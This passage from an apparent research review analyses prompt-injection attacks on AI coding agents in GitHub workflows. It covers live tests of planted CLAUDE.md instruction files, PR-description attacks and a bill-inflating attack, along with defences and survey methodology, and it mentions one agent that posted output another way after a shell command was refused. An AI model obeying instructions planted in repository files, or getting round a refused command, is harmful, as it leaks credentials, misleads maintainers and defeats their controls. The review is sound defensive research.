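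The flaw Microsoft found was in the action itself. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment in which the agent runs shell commands, but that protection did not cover the agent's file-reading tool. No project's workflow file could have shown this. In May 2026, two projects with identical workflow files could have differed in exposure if one was still running a version of Claude Code older than 2.1.128.

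Case reports can also correct a reader's judgement. Worty and Madder (2026), of the security company Depi, describe a scanner finding that customers thought was a false positive until a test reached a real release pipeline.

### Attacks in live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports failed attacks as well as successful ones, which avoids one weakness of case reports. The test system creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow on a real runner with a real token. Afterwards the system checks what happened in the repository, such as whether a credential appeared in a comment, and deletes everything. For attacks meant to make a code review miss a planted flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked each verdict.

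Researchers tried 11 attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Most attacks applied to only some of the workflows, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow. The researchers ran each combination five times with each model tested on it, and counted it as confirmed if the attack worked with at least one model.

One attack only runs up the project's bill by making the model produce a very long answer, at an estimated $1.11 per pull request. It worked on all four agents. The table shows the results with and without this attack, and then with only the newest model tested for each agent.

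| Agent | All attacks | Without the cost attack | Newest model, without the cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Codex | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini | 5 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Cline | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | Only one model tested |
| Total | 15 of 23 | 11 of 19 | 3 of 17 |

The attacks' 100% success rate against Codex therefore depends on older models, including the small GPT-4o mini. The success rate of 15 of 23 (65%) depends on which attacks, workflows and models the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed on GitHub. A GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that name the Claude Code action, but the tests do not show how many of them have settings like those tested.

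Success rates varied widely with where the outsider put the text. Only one of the six combinations that used the body of an issue succeeded, against Cline with GPT-4o mini. Seven of the ten that used a pull request's description succeeded, including the four cost attacks. All seven that used an agent's instruction file succeeded with at least one model. Most of the exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues found take their text from issues, where these attacks succeeded least often.

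In the instruction-file attacks, the outsider's pull request contains a file such as `CLAUDE.md`. If the workflow copies the pull request's files onto the runner, the agent may treat that file as guidance from the maintainers. For comparison, the researchers put the same instructions in a pull request's description. Among the seven models that followed an attacker's instruction file, the file worked and the description failed in 10 of 14 comparisons. A tool that traces text into a prompt would also miss these instruction files.

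Outsiders may not be able to carry out all of these attacks. The eight successes against Claude and Codex came from review workflows with the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. With that trigger, a run from a fork normally lacks the model key, and both actions also block outsiders by default. For Gemini, the researchers changed the trigger to `pull_request_target` so that the agent could get its key. Only two of the unmodified workflows, Claude's issue triage example and Cline's example, were clearly open to anyone. Both attacks on Claude's example failed, and two of the three on Cline's succeeded. GitInject is therefore stronger evidence of what an agent does with hostile text than of how often outsiders can deliver it.

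### What running a workflow shows that reading it cannot

The researchers dropped one attack that a reviewer with only the workflow file could easily have confirmed as a flaw. A language model had proposed it after examining the workflow, which repairs failed tests. The attack succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried again from an outside account with a fork, the workflow's job never ran, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information about forks that the workflow needs.

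Simulated tools have a similar problem. Isbarov and colleagues compared three existing test systems, which imitate an agent's tools, with real runs of the same 69 cases. In the real runs, 14 attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Real successes it predicted | Failures it wrongly predicted as successes | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
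| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two systems with the higher agreement predicted that every attack would fail. The simulators, none of which was designed for GitHub workflows, missed real attacks mainly because their imitation runners lacked the files and credentials that real runners contain. Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks also used imitation tools, but it counted the actions the model attempted, so missing files would have mattered mainly for attacks with several steps.

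Live tests have limits too. Every combination of attack, workflow and model gave the same result in all five runs, but no successes in five runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%. The researchers also ran ten paraphrases of each of two attacks against one Claude model. All the versions in instruction files succeeded and all those in pull request descriptions failed, so the exact wording is less likely to explain the results. A failed test also covers only the attack that was tried. Microsoft's researchers found nothing in an hour of automated testing from outside the Claude Code action, and discovered the flaw only after they gave the model the action's code.

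### Which defences held

The researchers also tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. For each defence, they checked how many of five legitimate review tasks the agent could still complete.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Remove the stored GitHub token from the runner's copy of the code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
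| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the pull request | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three measures above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let only trusted authors start the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three measures and the author check | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent give advice but not merge code | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The author check stopped all nine attacks because they all came from people outside the trusted list. This supports the surveys' emphasis on guards, though the result follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the attacker. The check also blocks automated review for every contributor not on the list.

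Without the author check, only the cost attack and a pull request description that persuaded the reviewer to overlook a flaw still worked against the combined measures. Neither needs a shell or a stolen credential. A survey that looks only for write access and secrets would miss the money the project loses to the first attack and the misleading review a maintainer gets from the second.

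## Why the published rates differ

Published rates for risky workflows and agents range from 99.8% of workflow files to one attack in 3.3 million posts. Few of these figures contradict each other, because the researchers sampled different projects, counted different things and accepted different evidence as confirmation.

| Study | Sampling frame | Date of data | Unit | What counts | Validation | Headline rate |
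|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | Repositories whose workflows had acted on GitHub | 2019 to July 2021 | Workflow | No `permissions` field | No check of what tokens could do | 99.8% |
| Muralee and colleagues | Public repositories named in GH Archive | Late 2022 | Workflow | Alert for untrusted text reaching a command | 5,643 alerts checked, 93.9% confirmed | 1.0% |
| Huang and Lin | Popular, active projects created before 2023 | September 2024 | Workflow | No `permissions` field | 40 scanner reports, all correct | 74.9% |
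| Wang and colleagues | Files that call one of 1,035 AI-related actions | Published May 2026 | Workflow | Untrusted text can steer an agent, or a script through a model's answer | All 519 alerts checked, 95.6% confirmed | 3.7% |
| Khelifi and colleagues | GitHub Agentic Workflows in projects with at least 10 stars | To August 2026 | Markdown file | Instructions include a defence against prompt injection | Two readers, differences settled by discussion | 9.4% |
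| Kapner and colleagues | Projects that advertise agent tooling | September 2026 | Repository | Unpinned tool server or broad approval | Second program and one human reviewer | 15.4% |
| Ogenrwot and colleagues | Active repositories with at least 300 commits, no forks | October 2026 | Repository | Strong evidence of an agent in a workflow | Two readers, 576 records | 2.3% |
| Nakibly and Babo | Public issues, pull requests and comments | August 2025 to September 2026 | Post | Hidden text that attacks somebody's agent | 5,251 candidates read by hand | 1 in 3.3 million |
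| Isbarov and colleagues | Workflows the researchers chose | 2026 | Attack paired with a workflow | Attack works with at least one model | Live runs, five per model | 65% |

None of these rates measures the share of public repositories that have an exposed workflow. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they looked only at files that call certain actions, and most of their confirmed cases involve plain language-model calls.

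### How the researchers found their projects

Ogenrwot and colleagues selected repositories whether or not they had an agent, so they could estimate how many projects have one. Wang and colleagues' 3.7% figure, by contrast, applies only to workflows that already call a known action.

Kapner and colleagues' search favoured projects that advertise agent tools. They gave no confidence intervals because they had not drawn a random sample. These projects probably configure agents more heavily than most, and a scanner has more places to find a problem in a larger setup. The median setup had six components and the largest had 500.

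Even a broad sample leaves projects out. Ogenrwot and colleagues excluded 143,943 repositories with no commits for a year. If none of those had one, including them would lower the share of projects with an agent from 2.3% to about 1.4%. The rate also depends on the age of the projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes coding agents as already ubiquitous in its sample of newly created projects, many of them built almost entirely by agents. A study that requires 300 commits includes only the busiest new projects.

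Researchers who search for files instead of sampling repositories depend on GitHub's code search, which returns at most 1,000 results per query. They can get around this limit by splitting a query into file-size ranges. Khelifi and colleagues found 25,227 candidate files this way for GH-AWTrace, the collection of run logs. They then had to check the matches, and found that 63 files had the identifying comment not at the top, where the compiler puts it, but elsewhere in the file. They could not retrieve another 150 files.

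In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues warn that the totals on GitHub's search page are imprecise, can include false positives and do not give the number of repositories. Isbarov and colleagues' search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that name the Claude Code action, while Wang and colleagues had collected 5,212 a few months earlier. Real growth probably explains part of the gap, but forks and the search method may also contribute, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

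Forks can inflate a count because each one starts with a copy of the original's files. In their study of Markdown files, Khelifi and colleagues did not ask GitHub to include forks, and found 4,533 generated workflows in 1,528 repositories. For GH-AWTrace, they included forks and found 25,014 in 5,051 repositories. The second search also came later and covered an extra file extension, and they do not report how many of the files were in forks. Star filters lower the count, and requiring ten stars removed 76% of the 1,528 repositories.

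Separate projects can also contain the same file because they copied a template. Counting the 93 copies of GitHub's old summary template as one would reduce the 519 reports from Wang and colleagues' tool to 427. Someone planning repairs needs the count of 519, while 427 is the right count for studying how often developers make the mistake.

None of these surveys covers private repositories. Robbes and colleagues point out that agents are expensive, so developers whose employers pay for them may use them very differently from open-source contributors who buy their own subscriptions. They suggest studying open-source projects with heavy company involvement as a partial substitute. That might help estimate agent use, but it would help less with exposure, because strangers normally can't open an issue in a private repository.

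### Agents in workflows and agents anywhere

In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents. That is roughly ten times the share that Ogenrwot and colleagues found in newer data. Both estimates can be right, because Robbes and colleagues looked for any trace of an agent, such as a commit that names one as co-author. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop can leave such a trace in a project that has no agentic workflow. The higher figure is therefore not the share of projects exposed to strangers' text.

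Traces of agent use are incomplete. More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found signs of an agent had none in their commits, so a search of commits alone would have missed them. About 20% of projects with agent instruction or configuration files are set up so that Git leaves all of those files out of the repository, so surveys of public configuration files, like the one by Kapner and colleagues, miss these projects.

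The signs researchers use to identify agents also change meaning over time. `AGENTS.md` began as the instruction file for OpenAI's Codex, but many other agents now read it. A researcher who still treated it as a sign of Codex would overstate Codex's share.

### One set of facts, several percentages

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 workflows from 250 repositories. Fifty of the workflows call a language model, and 40 of those run an agent. Twenty of the agents start when somebody opens an issue or comments, and read what that person wrote. Sixteen of the 20 have a guard that blocks outsiders. Of the other four, three have a token that can write to the repository. The fourth has a read-only token and no secret except the key to its model.

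If the model key doesn't count, three workflows are exposed. Assume that each is in a different repository.

| Denominator | Calculation | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All workflows | 3 ÷ 1,000 | 0.3% |
| All repositories | 3 ÷ 250 | 1.2% |
| Workflows that call a language model | 3 ÷ 50 | 6% |
| Agentic workflows | 3 ÷ 40 | 7.5% |
| Agentic workflows that start on an issue or comment | 3 ÷ 20 | 15% |
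| Agentic workflows that start on an issue or comment and have no guard | 3 ÷ 4 | 75% |

Every figure in the table is correct, but the first makes the problem look rare and the last makes it look nearly universal. If the researchers count the model key as a secret, the fourth workflow is included too and every rate rises by a third, which brings the last to 100%.

The rate for Wang and colleagues' 496 confirmed cases also depends on the total used. The cases are 3.7% of the workflows that call an AI-related action, and they occur in 4.1% of the repositories. The researchers also downloaded the other workflow files in those repositories, 78,477 files in all, and the cases make up 0.6% of that total. Even the 0.6% is not a rate for GitHub as a whole, because every repository in the collection used one of the actions.

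### Why 2% of actions and 85% of workflows can both be right

Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 actions (2.0%) offer a check on who is calling. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of agentic workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict who can start them. The first figure alone could mislead readers into thinking that almost every agent is open to strangers.

But the first figure counts actions and the second counts workflows, and developers use a few actions far more than the rest. Wang and colleagues' data make it possible to move from one to the other in steps:

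| What is counted | With a caller check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All actions studied | 21 of 1,033 | 2.0% |
| Actions that use a language model | At most 21 of 732 | 2.9% |
| Actions that run an agent | At most 21 of 160 | 13.1% |
| Uses of the seven most popular agent actions | 5,704 of 6,795 | 83.9% |

The last step makes most of the difference. The first row counts every action equally, even one that nobody has installed, while the last row counts uses. Only two of the seven popular actions offer a check, but one of them is the Claude Code action, which alone accounts for 5,212 uses.

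The 83.9% and 85% figures are close partly by luck. The 83.9% figure is the share of uses in which a check is available, regardless of what starts the workflow or whether the maintainers left the check on. The 85% figure is the share in which a program detected a restriction, and it also covers agents that run without a dedicated action. The two figures are therefore compatible, but they don't confirm each other.

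The 2.0% figure is useful for judging how action developers design their products, but the workflow figure is a much better measure of how many agents a stranger can start. The remaining 15% of workflows is still a large group, though some of them may rely on checks that the program did not recognise.

### How much the checks establish

Most of these studies report high precision, so false alarms explain little of the difference between rates. On a poster about ARGUS, Muralee and colleagues report that 320 of 335 findings in actions were correct (95.5%), which is close to their precision for workflows and to Wang and colleagues' 95.6%. An error of 5% is too small to explain much of a tenfold difference between two studies.

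Missed flaws could matter much more. The published checks on ARGUS can't rule out that it finds only a quarter of the real flaws, in which case the true rate would be about four times the reported one. Kapner and colleagues did not measure recall, and Wang and colleagues looked for missed flaws only among the alerts from other tools.

High precision also depends partly on who checks the results. Muralee and colleagues judged the alerts of a tool they had built, as did Wang and colleagues. Someone who wrote a rule because a pattern looked dangerous will probably judge the pattern dangerous again when the tool reports it. Ogenrwot and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding the program's classification from the people who checked the files. Their task was also easier, because it is simpler to see whether a file runs an agent than whether an outsider could exploit it.

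Several teams used language models to label their data, and the accuracy of those labels depends heavily on how common the category is. Wang and colleagues' model agreed with human reviewers on 95.9% of the entries it made about actions. But for the caller check, a model that always answered "none" would be correct for 98% of the actions and miss all 21 that have one. A random sample of 100 actions would contain only about two with a check, too few to test the model's accuracy on that entry. The researchers also reviewed the most widely used actions by hand, so such mistakes would mostly affect actions that few people use.

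Nakibly and Babo's data show what happens when the category is very rare. Among the 5,251 items that reached human review, their model had labelled 32 of the 43 real attacks as attacks, or 74%. It had also put that label on 987 of the other 5,208 items, or 19%. Because there were over a hundred times as many harmless items as attacks, the false alarms swamped the correct labels:

32 ÷ (32 + 987) ≈ 3%

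A model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 80% if half of the items were attacks. A good result on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on GitHub, where attacks are scarce.

Khelifi and colleagues tested a model on the instruction labels that their readers had given to agentic workflows. It reached an F1 score of 0.818. The score combines precision and recall:

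F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 0.82 could come from a precision and recall of 82% each, or from a precision of 98% and a recall of only 70%. The score also covers all kinds of instruction together, and only 27 files contained a defence against prompt injection. The 9.4% in the table at the start of this section comes from the human readers, so the model's mistakes don't affect it, but they would affect a larger survey that used the model alone.

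### What a workflow file leaves out

Most of these surveys are based on files, which record what maintainers asked for. A file can name a secret without showing whether the secret exists, whether it is still valid or what it gives access to. Repository settings can also override the file. In GH-AWTrace, the weekly workflow that proposes changes to a project's Copilot instructions was supposed to open a pull request, but the repository's settings prevented it. The agent saved its changes in a branch and an issue instead.

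Defaults cause the opposite mistake. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 2.7% of 1,120 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows declare a sandbox. GitHub's design puts the agent in a container by default, so a survey that counted the other 97.3% as running without a sandbox would be almost entirely wrong. Researchers have to know the default for each format before they can interpret a missing declaration.

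Some agent behavior can be found only by reading logs, not files. In one issue-triage run, the software refused the shell command that the agent tried to use to publish its summary, but the agent published it another way. Someone who read only the rule against that command might have concluded that the agent could not post anything.

In GH-AWTrace, 31.7% of the 562,877 logs with content belong to runs that GitHub recorded as failures. An attack could still succeed in a failed run, because the agent could leak a secret before crashing. In one example, the model provider rejected the agent's credentials after the agent had done part of its work.

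Run records are also incomplete. Khelifi and colleagues selected 2.45 million runs from a 90-day period and could not download a log for about a third of them. They linked each run to the workflow version their search had found, which may not be the version that ran. GitHub deletes run records after 400 days and the logs of public workflows after at most 90. Cline removed its triage workflow on February 9, 2026, so any logs of it would have disappeared by mid-May. Researchers can recover an old workflow file from a project's history years later, but they have to collect its logs before GitHub deletes them.

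### Reporting flaws and publishing lists

Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of their 343 new cases for reporting to the affected projects, but in 102 of these the project had no private channel for reporting a flaw. By publication they had formally reported only the other 85, leaving 258 cases (75%) without a formal report.

Muralee and colleagues faced the same obstacle three years earlier and opened public issues to ask for a private channel. These requests carry some risk, because someone who knows the researchers' work may guess that the project has a flaw and read its workflow file. Posting the details publicly would be worse, and saying nothing would leave the maintainers unaware. GitHub could ease the problem by making private reporting the default for public repositories.

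Disclosure also affects later measurements. Maintainers who receive a report may fix their workflows. A second survey of the same projects would then measure the effect of those reports as well as any general change in practice.

The teams made different choices about what to publish:

- Wang and colleagues name the project and the workflow file in the 26 cases where maintainers replied. Their list marks only 21 of these as fixed, so it may have identified some flaws before their repair.
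- Kapner and colleagues left repository names and links in their released data, and removed one value that looked like a credential. Most of their findings are settings that deserve a review, which makes a list of them less dangerous than a list of exploitable workflows.
- Nakibly and Babo removed usernames and credentials from their data but released the attack texts, with a warning, so that developers could test their agents. They name projects that attackers targeted, and argue that the attacks were already public and that most of the projects' agents had already been the subject of published research.

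Naming flawed projects lets other researchers check a result, but it also saves attackers the trouble of searching for projects that haven't been fixed. Keeping the list private gives maintainers some time, but the protection is limited because the workflow files are public and a competent attacker could search them too. Researchers could publish the full list of files they sampled without marking the flawed ones, and name a project only after its maintainers have fixed the flaw. Another team could then repeat the analysis on the same files, but an attacker with a suitable tool could do the same.
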